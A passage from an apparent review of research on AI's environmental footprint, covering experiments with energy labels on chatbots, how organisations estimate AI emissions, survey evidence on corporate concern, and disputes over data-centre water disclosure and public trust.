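Andersen, Herklotz and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Action?*, compared students on an AI learning platform who saw real-time feedback on carbon dioxide emissions with students who didn't. The group with feedback had lower emissions and used fewer tokens per prompt. This is the best evidence so far that feedback can change how people use a chatbot, because the study had a comparison group and recorded what students did. It doesn't show that feedback reduces AI use overall, since students can use fewer tokens per prompt but send more prompts. Andersen and colleagues say only that feedback can influence "selected measures" of use.

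Other studies found little change in how people write prompts. Participants in the five-day study with three modes didn't shorten theirs, even though the chatbot showed an energy estimate before they pressed send.

Klesel and Messer checked whether people who had chosen the green model then felt free to use it more, which psychologists call moral licensing. They found no clear sign of this: people who chose the green model sent a median of 4.5 prompts, and the others sent 4. But with groups of only 68 and 105 people, the test would often have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals vary). The paper compares people by the model they chose, not by whether they saw the energy grades, so it doesn't show whether the grades changed how much people used the chatbot. Other researchers could check this because the data are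 public.

### Changing attitudes and plans

The largest experiment tested messages instead of labels. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 US adults from Prolific to five groups. Two groups read that AI could sharply reduce energy use and emissions in buildings, and two read that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries. Within each pair, one text cited a scientist and the other a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

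The negative text gave totals for AI's electricity use rather than figures per query. It used de Vries's estimate that adding AI to every Google search would take 29.2 TWh a year, as much as Ireland uses. It also warned that AI's worldwide electricity use could reach that of the Netherlands, Argentina or Sweden.

Both messages changed beliefs considerably. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read nothing rated AI's effect on the environment 8.5 on average, or slightly positive. The positive text raised this rating by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4, to about −21. The negative text also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. The results were almost the same whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

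Participants also said how they expected their chatbot use to change over the next six months, again on a scale from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing averaged 25.9, so people mostly expected to use chatbots more. The negative text, which said that AI could use as much electricity as a country, lowered the average by 9.3 points, to about 17, so its readers still expected to use chatbots more on average.

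Based on a rough estimate from the standard errors, the negative text moved beliefs about the environment by about half a standard deviation and planned use by about a quarter or slightly less. This fits the idea that the effect shrinks at each step from belief to behaviour, and actual use would be a further step.

The positive text had no effect on planned chatbot use, but it raised interest in paying for a chatbot subscription by 8 points. This is odd, because the text was about heating and cooling buildings. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group very different technologies together as AI. If so, a story about a whole industry's electricity use could affect how people feel about asking a chatbot for a recipe.

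The negative text had no clear effect on interest in buying a subscription. Few participants already had one, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether people would cancel.

Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies was already fairly high, at about 42 on the same scale. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points, which is significant at the usual threshold only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test. The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. This is less surprising, since participants had just read praise of AI for saving energy in buildings.

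Both texts also made people feel slightly less informed about AI and the environment, perhaps because they had not realised how much there was to know.

The positive message is about efficient buildings, while the negative one mentions ChatGPT by name, so the experiment can't show that bad news affects chatbot use more than good news does. A fairer test would have compared the negative message with one saying that a chatbot query uses very little electricity.

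### Small samples and short tests

| Study | Participants | Length | Comparison group | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klesel and Messer | 365 UK workers | About 10 minutes | Yes | Choice of efficient model rose from 4.7% to 39.3% |
| Starke and colleagues | 93, mostly students and young adults | One survey | Yes | Low-impact choices rose from 17.8% to 23.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | 89 US students | One session | No; each student compared all modes | Preference for eco mode fell from about 45% to under 5% as delay grew |
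| *From Perception to Action* | 11 acquaintances | Five days | No | Lightest mode used for 56% of prompts |
| Graves and colleagues | 9 US students | One week | No | Awareness rose; total queries rose 18.6% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 US adults | One survey | Yes | Negative text lowered planned use by 9.3 points on a 200-point scale |

None of the studies in the table lasted longer than a week. People often stop noticing a new display, and some students in Graves and colleagues' study said they had become desensitised within days. Energy grades might stay effective for longer than running totals because they matter only when someone chooses a model. But many people choose a model once and keep it, so a company's default model could have more effect than any label. Klesel and Messer suggest making the small model the default, but they didn't test this.

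The participants were also unusual. Several studies recruited students or the researchers' own contacts, and the larger ones recruited people who do online tasks for money. Nobody's job or degree depended on the answers. A worker who picks the three-star model to plan an imaginary holiday loses nothing if the plan is poor, and might pick a different model for help with a tax return.

Participants can often guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. This is a serious problem here because the "right" answer is obvious. Klesel and Messer, for example, made everyone spend at least 30 seconds on the page with the labels. Kim and colleagues ran their study in an ethics course. Participants in the five-day study received two reminders a day and answered daily questions about their energy awareness, which could have raised that awareness even without the chatbot.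 Brodeur and colleagues asked readers what the text had said about AI's impact before asking for their own view.

This kind of pressure should make people look greener than they are, so the negative results are more believable in this respect than the positive ones. The students in Graves and colleagues' study knew they were testing a tool meant to make them use ChatGPT less, but as a group they didn't use it less. The same reasoning applies to the students in an ethics class who rejected the slow eco modes.

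The evidence shows that people respond to energy information when they choose between models, but the size of the effect in daily life is uncertain. The 35-point gain is probably near the upper end of what to expect there, because the choice had no consequences and the label was hard to miss.

### Would a true figure discourage people or reassure them?

Most of these experiments did not show people how little electricity an ordinary query uses. Klesel and Messer showed a grade without a quantity. Kim and colleagues converted savings into yearly totals because the savings per query were so small. Brodeur and colleagues used the consumption of whole countries, and GPTFootprint used figures that now look far too high.

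An accurate grade can still give people the wrong idea of the scale of energy use. The difference between a B and an F could be as little as a third of a watt-hour, which is the difference between Mixtral and Llama. Klesel and Messer acknowledge that their label might work less well on people who have heard that one person's use is negligible. Some students in Graves and colleagues' study already believed this, even though the display they saw exaggerated their impact.

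The chatbot in *From Perception to Action* is the main exception, because it based its estimates on figures of around 0.3 Wh for a GPT-4o query. Its users still chose the lightest mode more than half the time, so a low estimate doesn't necessarily stop people from choosing a lighter model. But the study had only 11 participants and no control group, so it can't show that a low estimate helps. One participant said that plain energy figures didn't help much and asked for something that "speaks a bit more to the heart".

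Whether the true figure reassures people must depend partly on what they believed before. The same study's survey offers some evidence of those beliefs, but not in the figure it emphasises, that 88.3 per cent of respondents misjudged a chatbot's energy use. That figure matches the share who said a ChatGPT query uses two, five or ten times as much energy as a Google search. But the study's own estimates imply a ratio of 7.5 to 10, so the 25 people who answered "ten" were about right. Counting them as correct leaves 61 per cent who gave a wrong ratio, and even that relies on an estimate of a search's energy use, which nobody knows well.

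Another question asked how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as charging an iPhone. The researchers put the answer at 30 to 40, which wasn't one of the options. Of the 77 respondents, 60 chose 50 or more, so they underestimated a prompt's energy use and would have found the truth slightly worse than expected. But four of the five options were too high, so people who were guessing would mostly have underestimated it too. The respondents were also largely academics and software developers. People who believe that an AI-written email takes a bottle of water would find the true figure very reassuring.

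For ordinary text questions, an accurate display would probably reassure more people than it discouraged, especially among those worried enough to have cut down on their use. It could instead discourage people who make videos or run coding agents, because those tasks use far more electricity. A display that gives every query the same average, as GPTFootprint did, doesn't show users which changes to their use would save the most.

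A registered trial may provide a better test. Abel and Kalra (2026), in *Perceptions of AI and the Environment*, planned to recruit 1,400 people in the US and divide them into three equal groups. One would read about local effects of AI such as water shortages near data centres, one would learn how much energy different AI tasks use, and one would be a control. The trial would measure attitudes, planned use, and whether people use AI in a task during the experiment. That last measure would show what people do soon after learning the figures, though not whether the effect lasts. Data collection was due to end on 31 May 2026, but in June the registry still listed the trial as in development, with no results.

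## Environmental cost in the decisions of companies, universities and public bodies

When an employer or university sets a default model, it chooses for thousands of people, including those who would never look at an energy label. So far, concern about environmental cost seems to have changed organisations' written policies more than how much AI they use. This concern sometimes affects which service they buy or where it runs, but the evidence for this is limited.

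Organisations also answer to more people than a private user does. Many have published targets for cutting their emissions, and staff, customers and auditors can hold them to those targets. The usual standard for counting emissions, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, divides them into three scopes. Scope 1 covers the fuel a company burns, Scope 2 the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 everything else in its supply chain. A ChatGPT subscription falls under Scope 3, Category 1, which covers purchased goods and services.

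Under these rules, students who use free chatbots on their own accounts add nothing to their university's reported emissions. If the university buys licences for them, its reported emissions go up, even if the students use AI exactly as before.

### From an invoice to tonnes of carbon dioxide

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper, works through the calculation for FinCo, an invented financial firm that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model for its staff and a customer chatbot. The steps are:

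1. List every AI service the firm pays for and how people reach it, such as chat assistants, coding tools and direct connections from the firm's own software.
2. Make a first estimate from the invoices. The average for data processing and hosting is 0.134 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per dollar, which gives 13.4 tonnes.
3. Where logs exist, replace dollars with tokens. FinCo's software sent 13.2 billion tokens to the model and received 4.4 billion. At 0.32 Wh per thousand input tokens and 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens, the computers used about 8,450 kWh. A PUE of 1.45 raises that to 12,250 kWh.
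4. Multiply by the emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre. At 282 grams per kilowatt-hour, a figure for part of the eastern US, the result is 3.45 tonnes.
5. Add a share of the emissions from making the hardware (about 0.2 tonnes) and from training the model (1.76 tonnes).
6. If the supplier publishes its own figures, use those instead. The white paper uses Google's figures for Gemini as a stand-in.

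| What FinCo knows | Total, local grid | Total, crediting clean power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending only | 13.4 tonnes | – |
| Total tokens, with US averages | 9.1 tonnes | – |
| Input tokens, output tokens and region | 5.4 tonnes | 3.7 tonnes |
| Supplier's published figures | 4.5 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |

The third row is probably too high because it counts the data centre's overhead twice. The white paper derives its energy per token from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median prompt, which already includes that overhead, and then multiplies by PUE. Without that multiplication, the electricity accounts for 2.4 tonnes rather than 3.45. But the total could easily go back up, because Google didn't say how long its median prompt was and the white paper assumed 500 tokens. If the true length was 250, each token took twice as much energy.

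All of FinCo's estimates are small. Even the highest is less than what, by Masley's figures, an average American causes in a year, which is between 14 and 15 tonnes of emissions.

### Where supplier data runs out

A firm can complete the third step only if it knows how many tokens it used. Companies that connect their own software to a model can find this number in their logs. Those whose staff use ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot or similar assistants often see only credits or a count of interactions, so they have to estimate emissions from the amount they were billed. Trace, a carbon accounting service, does this automatically by applying a general emissions factor for software subscriptions to a customer's spending on AI tools.

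Multiplying the number of prompts by a typical figure of 0.3 Wh can greatly underestimate an institution's AI electricity use. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled an Australian university with 20,000 students. This method missed about 70 per cent of the modelled electricity use in 2026 and 93 per cent in a scenario for 2030. The most demanding tenth of requests used about 60 per cent of the energy, and agents made extra calls to the model that are not included in a count of users' prompts.

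Even so, the university's total was only 17.3 MWh a year, about as much as one and a half US homes use. The 2030 scenario, intended as a stress test, has a mean of 287 MWh, or about 26 homes' use. Both figures depend on assumed models and task mixes rather than meter readings. The range for 2026 runs from 3.1 MWh to 47.1 MWh, which is little more than four homes' use.

Companies often don't know where the computing happens, either. The company CNaught estimated the emissions from its use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without knowing the location or having hourly or daily usage data, according to Sodali's *Getting a grasp on your company's AI emissions*. The carbon intensity of electricity varies more than fivefold between US regions, so a wrong guess about location can distort the estimate more than an error in the token count.

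Reports from cloud companies are of limited help. The white paper found that the emissions dashboards from Amazon and Microsoft didn't show emissions from hosted AI models separately from those of other services. Google publishes a figure per prompt, but it is a median for all Gemini users, so a customer can't tell how it applies to its own work.

Training is the least certain part of FinCo's estimated emissions because developers don't disclose how many tokens a model processes over its lifetime. Training would make up 83 per cent of the emissions if that total were 10 trillion, but only 5 per cent if it were 1,000 trillion. FinCo's lowest estimate, 3.2 tonnes, is supposedly the most precise, but it appears to include the same 1.76 tonnes for training as the others. If so, more than half of it is an assumption.

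Firms that want to report their water use face similar problems. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) starts from the same token and energy data, but notes that suppliers publish figures for either water withdrawal or water consumption and often don't say which.

ITPro's *Third-party AI tools are muddying sustainability metrics* reports research by the consultancy Capgemini in which 74 per cent of executives said that limited transparency from AI providers made it hard to measure generative AI's environmental impact. Since 68 per cent also cited a lack of awareness among their own leaders, some may be using the limited transparency as an excuse not to try.

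Spending-based estimates are also a poor guide to cutting emissions. *Enhancing Scope 3 Emissions Estimations for Cloud Computing* (Choi and Potorke, 2026) found them too coarse for managing the emissions from cloud services at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. FinCo's reported emissions would halve if it negotiated a 50 per cent discount without changing its use, but would stay the same if it moved its work to a data centre with much cleaner electricity.

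### Do organisations use less AI?

Sustainability staff seem to use AI more than most of their colleagues do. If environmental concern made organisations use less AI, the effect should appear first among these staff, who know the most about emissions and look worst if they ignore their own. Assemble's *2026 Decision Intelligence Benchmark* (2026) surveyed 66 corporate leaders in sustainability and related fields early in the year, and 57 per cent said their teams used public chatbots daily. Average daily use across three kinds of AI tool was 42 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in other business functions.

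Their most common reason for distrusting public AI was inaccurate answers, cited by 80 per cent, while 71 per cent cited privacy or security. Environmental cost isn't among the reasons Assemble reports, but the question was about trust, and people can trust an answer while objecting to the electricity used to produce it.

Carbon Pulse's *Sustainability professionals not overly concerned by AI's environmental impact* (2026) describes a June report which found that concerns about accuracy deterred sustainability teams more than AI's demand for water and energy did. About 60 per cent of teams wanted to use more AI in the coming year. Environmental concerns could still deter some teams.

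In an older and more widely quoted survey, Salesforce, a software company that sells AI products, worked with the pollster YouGov to question 452 sustainability professionals in the US, the UK and Canada in June 2024. Nearly four in ten worried that AI would harm sustainability efforts at their own organisation, while 58 per cent believed that AI's benefits would outweigh its risks "when solving the climate crisis". That wording prompts people to think about what AI might do for the climate, so the 58 per cent figure is weak evidence of whether they think their employer's chatbots are worth the electricity.

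Trellis' *Sustainability execs grapple with AI dilemma, survey finds* understated respondents' concern about AI's emissions. It reported that nearly a third thought cutting them should be a priority. In Salesforce's own account, nearly a third of sustainability leaders called it a high priority, and 81 per cent called it a priority. The article's update date of January 2026 also makes the data look more recent than they are.

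Some professionals do avoid using AI. In *Sustainability professionals respond to the paradox of AI*, Kajimura reports a 2026 poll of 195 readers of Trellis, which Kajimura runs. In the poll, 78 per cent used AI in their daily work and 22 per cent didn't or had deliberately stopped. The 22 per cent includes people who had never found a use for AI, so the share who abstain for environmental reasons must be smaller. One respondent was still waiting for a use that justified the energy. Another avoided AI but found that it "keeps creeping in" through workplace software, which suggests that employees who decide not to use AI can't always avoid it.

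The one figure that might show organisations cutting back comes from Capgemini, which found that the share using generative AI for sustainability work fell from 65 per cent in 2024 to 52 per cent in 2025. Capgemini suggests that concern about the technology's environmental impact could be one reason, since 57 per cent of executives said boards were discussing it. This explanation is a guess, because boards can discuss a problem without acting on it. The 2023 figure was 56 per cent, so 2024 may have been an unusual year. Disappointment with the results would explain the fall equally well.

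Universities affect AI use through their rules and workloads as well as their purchases. For *Knowing but not acting*, Parekh, Farook and colleagues interviewed 26 students in the UK, the US and the Netherlands. Nine of the 12 who cared most about climate change said AI's environmental impact had already affected their use. But students mostly wanted to cut personal uses, such as travel planning, and kept using AI for their studies. Many felt they needed it to keep up, and one said "the bar is set higher" now that so many others use it.

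One student's anthropology department banned using AI to write essays but allowed using it to understand theories. Such rules usually aim to protect academic honesty, but they can also reduce electricity use. They could reduce it more than an environmental appeal would, because they restrict AI use for academic work, which students concerned about the environment were least willing to give up.

### Which AI they buy, and where it runs

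According to *New Zealanders worry about AI's environmental impact* (Lagonsin, 2026), the telecoms company One New Zealand moved its work on Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents, from the United States to Sweden. The company estimates that this cut its AI-related carbon emissions by 83 per cent. Its head of corporate affairs and sustainability called sustainability "part of the trust equation" with customers.

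The move shows how an organisation can cut emissions without using less AI. If FinCo's electricity became cleaner by the same proportion, its 5.4 tonnes of emissions would fall by nearly 3 tonnes, but its invoice-based estimate would stay at 13.4 tonnes. The move may reduce total emissions by less than the company's accounts show, because other customers can use the capacity it gave up in the United States.

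One New Zealand also commissioned a survey of 1,001 New Zealanders. It found that 45 per cent were concerned about the environmental impact of businesses using AI, rising to 63 per cent among people aged 18 to 24. When concerned respondents chose the most important actions for businesses, 35 per cent picked renewable energy, 32 per cent lower energy use and 28 per cent transparency about the impact. Renewable energy was therefore at least as popular as lower energy use, and a company can adopt it while continuing to use chatbots. The company had an interest in finding that customers value what it was already doing, and the results Lagonsin reports don't show whether anyone would change provider because of AI's environmental impact.

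Buyers can also ask for environmental data in their contracts. The white paper recommends that customers first request the model's name, its energy use per thousand tokens, its emissions per million tokens and the region where it runs. It also refers buyers to guidance from the Business Council on Climate Change, a coalition. Fair Play Talks reports similar advice from the consultancy BearingPoint, whose research found that 41 per cent of chief information officers lacked sufficient emissions data from suppliers.

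A clause that requires data doesn't reduce emissions by itself, but it helps if the buyer uses the data to compare suppliers, or if enough customers ask for the same figures that a supplier finds it easier to publish them. A customer like FinCo, with $100,000 to spend, is unlikely to get special treatment from a large AI company on its own, so it has good reason to join a buying coalition. A clause that names an acceptable region could reduce emissions more directly.

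Organisations have more control over default models. van Laarhoven (2025), in *Embedding Environmental Sustainability in GenAI Usage*, a master's thesis written with the consultancy EY, designed a package of energy-efficient model settings and a monitoring dashboard for employees who respond mainly to outside pressure. Survey respondents and the experts interviewed judged the design favourably, but the thesis didn't measure what employees did with it. The experts also warned that the extra computing for such tools could offset some of the savings.

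The savings from a smaller default model depend on which requests it handles. In Garland and Heneghan's model, the least demanding 90 per cent of requests use about 40 per cent of the electricity. If the university moved all of these to a model that needs 15 per cent as much energy, the ratio between Mixtral and Llama in Oviedo and colleagues' figures, it would save about a third of its total electricity use for AI, or 6 MWh a year. Halving the energy used by the most demanding 10 per cent would save almost as much. A university that makes a small model the default for chat but leaves reasoning and agents unrestricted would therefore miss much of the possible saving.

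It's also hard for outsiders to tell why an organisation chose a smaller model. Suppliers charge by the token and usually charge less for small models, so the aim could be to save money or to reduce environmental impact. According to ITPro's account of the Capgemini research, 31 per cent of organisations had taken steps to make their generative AI more sustainable, while more than half used or planned to use smaller models or renewable power. Some of these organisations would probably have wanted smaller models for their price alone.

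### A Danish city's climate nudges

ITK Dev's *Climate Awareness for AI Usage* (2026) is a draft plan for AarhusAI, a Danish municipal project. The plan aims to help public employees make informed choices without blocking their work or making them feel guilty, and it states that "the goal is not to reduce AI usage."

One proposed design for a workplace AI system shows a leaf beside the text box. The leaf turns from green to yellow to orange as a prompt becomes longer or more complex. A running total would show the carbon dioxide from each session, and a personal dashboard would show use over time. The system could also suggest a lighter model for simple tasks and reuse answers to questions that colleagues have already asked. It could detect chains of needless work, such as when one employee generates a long email and another asks AI to summarise it.

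ITK Dev recommends starting with the leaf, partly because it needs no data from suppliers. But a short prompt can produce a long answer, so "write a 20-page report on cycling policy" could get a green leaf. Employees who trusted the leaf might shorten their prompts and save almost nothing. The plan's warning about long outputs looks more promising.

The plan still needs baseline measurements and user tests, and one of its open questions is whether the leaf changes behaviour at all. A city platform would be a good place to test this. For several months, it could show the leaf to a random half of employees as they do work that matters to them, and record every employee's model choices and total tokens.

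### Concern without much priority

Worry about AI's environmental cost is common within companies but rarely decisive. The Conference Board, a business membership organisation, surveyed more than 60 sustainability leaders at large companies in 2025. Only 5 per cent were unconcerned about AI's environmental footprint, but just 4 per cent said environmental sustainability was core to their company's responsible AI efforts. Another 9 per cent called it a major consideration. It came second to ethics, bias and safety for 31 per cent, and was minor or not a priority for 42 per cent.

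Formal rules are also less common than AI use. BSR and GlobeScan's *State of Sustainable Business 2026* (2026) surveyed 124 sustainability professionals at companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. Half said their companies used AI for sustainability reporting, but only a third said they had formal governance of AI's environmental and social impacts. The share with environmental rules may be well below a third, because a company whose policy covered only bias or jobs could also have answered yes.

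For a company that buys a modest amount of AI, business travel or buildings may well offer larger emissions savings, so a manager with limited time could reasonably start there. Yeardley, writing for accountants, argues that companies with net-zero targets shouldn't treat AI as free of impact just because each query emits little. That is a good reason to include AI's emissions in the accounts and check how fast they are growing, but a weak reason to restrict ordinary chatbot use.

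One of Kajimura's respondents described a sharper conflict, between boards that want AI everywhere and sustainability officers who have to cut emissions by 30 per cent by 2030. The respondent thought it was becoming "mathematically impossible" for many digital enterprises to do both. This is very unlikely to be true of an AI customer like FinCo, whose total AI use emits less than one average American does. It is much more plausible for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose emissions have risen as they built data centres for AI.

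## Disclosure, secrecy and trust in the numbers

Most figures for AI's environmental cost come from companies that want the cost to look small, or from outsiders who have to estimate what the companies don't publish. Arguments over these figures might reduce public acceptance of AI even where the true cost is low, and there are two accounts of how this could happen.

One view is that exaggerated figures, such as a bottle of water per email, make people oppose AI, and that better information would reduce the opposition. Survey respondents say that favourable facts about water reassure them, but nobody has shown that the reassurance lasts. Another view is that people distrust AI companies because they are secretive and publish selective figures, and so reasonably discount any number the companies publish. The evidence for this view is mostly a few local cases and a general distrust of AI companies.

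### What each account predicts

If exaggeration is the main problem, the people who believe the highest figures should be the most opposed. A correct figure should lower their opposition and keep it lower, and it shouldn't matter much who supplies it.

If distrust is the main problem, we should expect the same figure to persuade fewer people when it comes from a company than when it comes from an independent body. We should also expect secrecy to provoke opposition even when a data centre uses little water, and residents to prefer an audited figure to one that nobody can check, even if the audited figure is less flattering.

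Under both accounts, complete, audited figures would help wherever the true environmental impact is low. The accounts differ over companies that publish a favourable figure without the method behind it. Both could be partly right, since exaggerated estimates spread more easily when there is no official figure to compare them with.

### What the companies have published

Older technology companies publish more about their climate impact than newer AI developers. *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft disclose their emissions and have net-zero goals. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed no emissions, made no net-zero pledges and published no sustainability reports, though both were preparing to go public. Anthropic had, however, joined Frontier, a carbon-removal coalition.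 In November, *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) reported that the company was relying on gas to power its upcoming data centres and said little about the effect on the climate.

| Company | Published by November 2026 | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Energy, cooling water and emissions for the median Gemini text prompt, with the method; company-wide emissions | Mean prompt; images and video; water used by power stations |
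| Microsoft | Company-wide emissions; on-site water per kilowatt-hour by location | AI as a separate item |
| Meta | Company-wide emissions; water used to generate its electricity; training emissions for Llama 3 | AI as a separate item |
| Amazon | Company-wide emissions | AI as a separate item |
| Mistral AI | Life-cycle figures for one model, including water per reply | Electricity per reply |
| OpenAI | Altman's energy and water figures for an average query | The method behind them; any emissions report before November |
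| Anthropic | Pledges on electricity costs | Any emissions report before November |
| SpaceXAI | – | Emissions from its language models |

Even a full corporate report contains little information about AI. Masanet told Marketplace (*How much is AI contributing to climate change?*, 2026) that few if any technology companies list AI separately, and outsiders often can't tell whether a data centre is running AI or streaming films.

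A California law, SB 253, now requires the newer companies to publish some emissions data. It applies to about 2,500 companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue. The detailed rules took effect on 12 October, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), and the first reports were due in the second week of November. These reports cover only emissions from the fuel a company burns itself and the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2).

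Just before the deadline, a federal appeals court let this reporting go ahead but blocked the state from enforcing the next stage, Scope 3 reporting, which covers supply chains (Mirza, 2026, *What’s next for California’s climate laws following an appeals court split decision*). The ruling also halted SB 261, a companion law on climate-related financial risk.

The blocked part could matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that buys computing from a cloud provider can count the electricity under Scope 3, so its Scope 1 and 2 total may include little of the energy that runs its models. The provider's report would include that energy, but combined with the energy used for everything else the provider does. A low total from an AI developer in these first reports would therefore be weak evidence that its models use little energy.

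Google's emissions can appear to be falling or rising, depending on which sources are counted. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* reports that the company's emissions from data centre energy fell by 12 per cent in 2024, while its total emissions rose by 11 per cent. The rise came from its supply chain, including making AI hardware and constructing data centres.

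### OpenAI's promises to publish more

OpenAI promised in January 2026 that its data centres would use little water, but it gave no detailed figures, according to The Verge (cited in Republic World, 2026). Its later promises were more specific. In July it said it would pay an independent auditor to check whether it keeps its commitments at a planned site in Georgia (Axios, *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia*, 2026). In August it promised to publish yearly reports on water and energy use at a site in Pike County, Ohio, where it plans to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing (OpenAI, 2026).

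The Ohio announcement says that once the cooling system is full, the site should use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. That is plausible for sealed, air-cooled equipment. But running at 8 gigawatts all year, the site would use about 70 TWh of electricity, and generating that would consume about 220 billion litres of water at the US average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour. OpenAI expects the site to need new gas plants, which would probably use less water per kilowatt-hour than average. Even a tenth of the total would be more than four times what Google's Council Bluffs data centre consumed in 2024. If the yearly reports count only on-site water, they could be accurate and still leave out nearly all the water the project uses.

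### Towns that kept the figures confidential

Some data centre builders sign non-disclosure agreements with local officials, who then can't tell the people they represent what they know about a project.

The best-known dispute over water records was in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon where Google runs data centres. In 2021 The Oregonian newspaper asked for records of Google's water use. The city went to court to withhold them, arguing that they were a trade secret. While the case was pending, the city council approved a water agreement for more Google data centres. The city settled in December 2022 and released the records, which confirmed some residents' suspicion that Google's water use was high. Google had used about 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water.

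Microsoft's water figures for Wisconsin, including the daily peak of 700,000 gallons, also became public through a lawsuit. An environmental law group sued the city of Racine for the records in 2025, and the city then released them. The yearly total was about 8.4 million gallons, about a fortieth of Google's in The Dalles. Releasing that total at the start might have reassured people, although the peak would still have concerned anyone responsible for the water pipes.

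These cases support the second account in one respect, because in both of them secrecy shifted attention from water use to what officials were hiding. They also show that a withheld figure isn't necessarily a bad one, though a resident might assume it is. Companies also keep figures secret so that competitors can't work out how much computing they have. However, both cases ended up in court, which makes them unusual, and there is no comparison with similar towns that published everything from the start.

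OpenAI pledged in November 2026 not to use NDAs. It will ask only for "narrow protections" for security information, trade secrets, and proprietary or competitively sensitive information, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). It also pledged to publish construction plans and noise projections before it builds, give annual updates, and set out the terms for each site in a public document. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* presents these as commitments to the communities where the company builds.

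The pledge's effect will depend on its exceptions. The Dalles withheld Google's water use as a trade secret, and a company could use the same argument while keeping a promise like OpenAI's. The pledge would be stronger if the company also agreed never to treat its water and electricity use as trade secrets.

The announcement came two days after an election in which data centres were a major issue, which also gave critics a reason to doubt OpenAI's motives. The company says it was working on the pledges before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*). That may well be true, since it made the promises for Georgia and Ohio in the summer.

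### Altman calls the water claims "fake"

At an Indian Express event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, an interviewer asked Altman about ChatGPT's water use. He called claims that it uses gallons of water per query "completely untrue, totally insane" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). TechRadar's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'* also quotes him as calling the concern "totally fake" but admitting that water had been an issue when "we used to do evaporative cooling in data centers".

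Altman was right that a query doesn't use gallons of water. A US gallon is about 3,800 mL, which is thousands of times the best estimate for an ordinary text query and seven times the Washington Post's figure for an AI-written email. His claim that data centres no longer evaporate water for cooling is less well supported. His figures from June 2025 imply about 0.95 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, far too much for data centres that don't use evaporative cooling. Either OpenAI's suppliers changed their cooling very quickly or he was mainly describing newer sites. A new water figure, published with its method, would show which explanation is right.

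Altman accepted that it was "fair" to worry about AI's energy use, but added that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". Much of the reaction was to this comparison. It drew criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman* mocked it as "one hell of a take".

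As the story spread, later accounts presented Altman's denial of one exaggerated claim as a denial of the whole problem. TechSpot reported that he had called "water-related worries" fake. *AI vs Climate* (Gusain, 2026) correctly quotes his remark that ChatGPT doesn't use gallons of water, but describes him as dismissing concerns about AI's environmental toll. A picture caption in it says that he "defends using gallons of water resource for AI".

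The episode fits both accounts. Altman was correcting a real exaggeration, as the first account recommends, but he offered no data and had an obvious interest in the answer. Hostile headlines don't show what the public thought, and no poll seems to have measured opinion before and after the remark. A less combative answer might also have been received better, even from him.

### Telling voters that data centres recycle water

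The strongest apparent evidence for the first account comes from the Rainey Center, a US policy organisation. In February 2026 it gave 1,008 registered voters a statement that modern data centres recycle water much as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that 33 per cent said this made them more supportive of data centres and 13 per cent less supportive, a net shift of +20 points. The net shift was +23 among Republicans, +22 among independents and +17 among Democrats.

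When the Rainey Center repeated the test with 1,010 voters in May, 37 per cent said they were more supportive and 6 per cent said they were less supportive. The organisation concludes that opposition rests on "a foundation of misinformation that crumbles when voters get the facts".

A net shift of +31 doesn't mean that support rose by 31 points. The question was "Does knowing this information change your view of data centers?", and people could answer "somewhat more supportive" whether they already liked data centres or still opposed them. Suppose 100 voters rate data centres from 0 to 10, and 37 of them move up by one point while 6 move down by one. The net shift is +31, but the average rating rises by only 0.31 points, and perhaps nobody changes sides. The published results don't show whether the real changes were larger or smaller than this. In May, 29 per cent of voters viewed data centres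 favourably and 48 per cent unfavourably, but the Rainey Center doesn't report asking for this rating again after the statement.

People are also bad at reporting how much a message has changed their minds. Someone who reads a reassuring fact and is then asked whether it helped may say yes out of politeness, or because that seems the reasonable answer. Without a control group, researchers cannot separate this effect from real changes of mind. Any real change may also fade within days, or disappear when an opponent points out what the statement left out. Campaigners against a data centre would point this out, but nobody in the survey heard the other side.

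The statement didn't mention that a data centre with a sealed circuit may still evaporate water outdoors. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an industry report by Xylem and Global Water Intelligence, which found that 56 per cent of the world's data centres still use evaporative cooling in some form. The statement also left out the water used by power stations. Voters who became more supportive may therefore have replaced one wrong belief with another.

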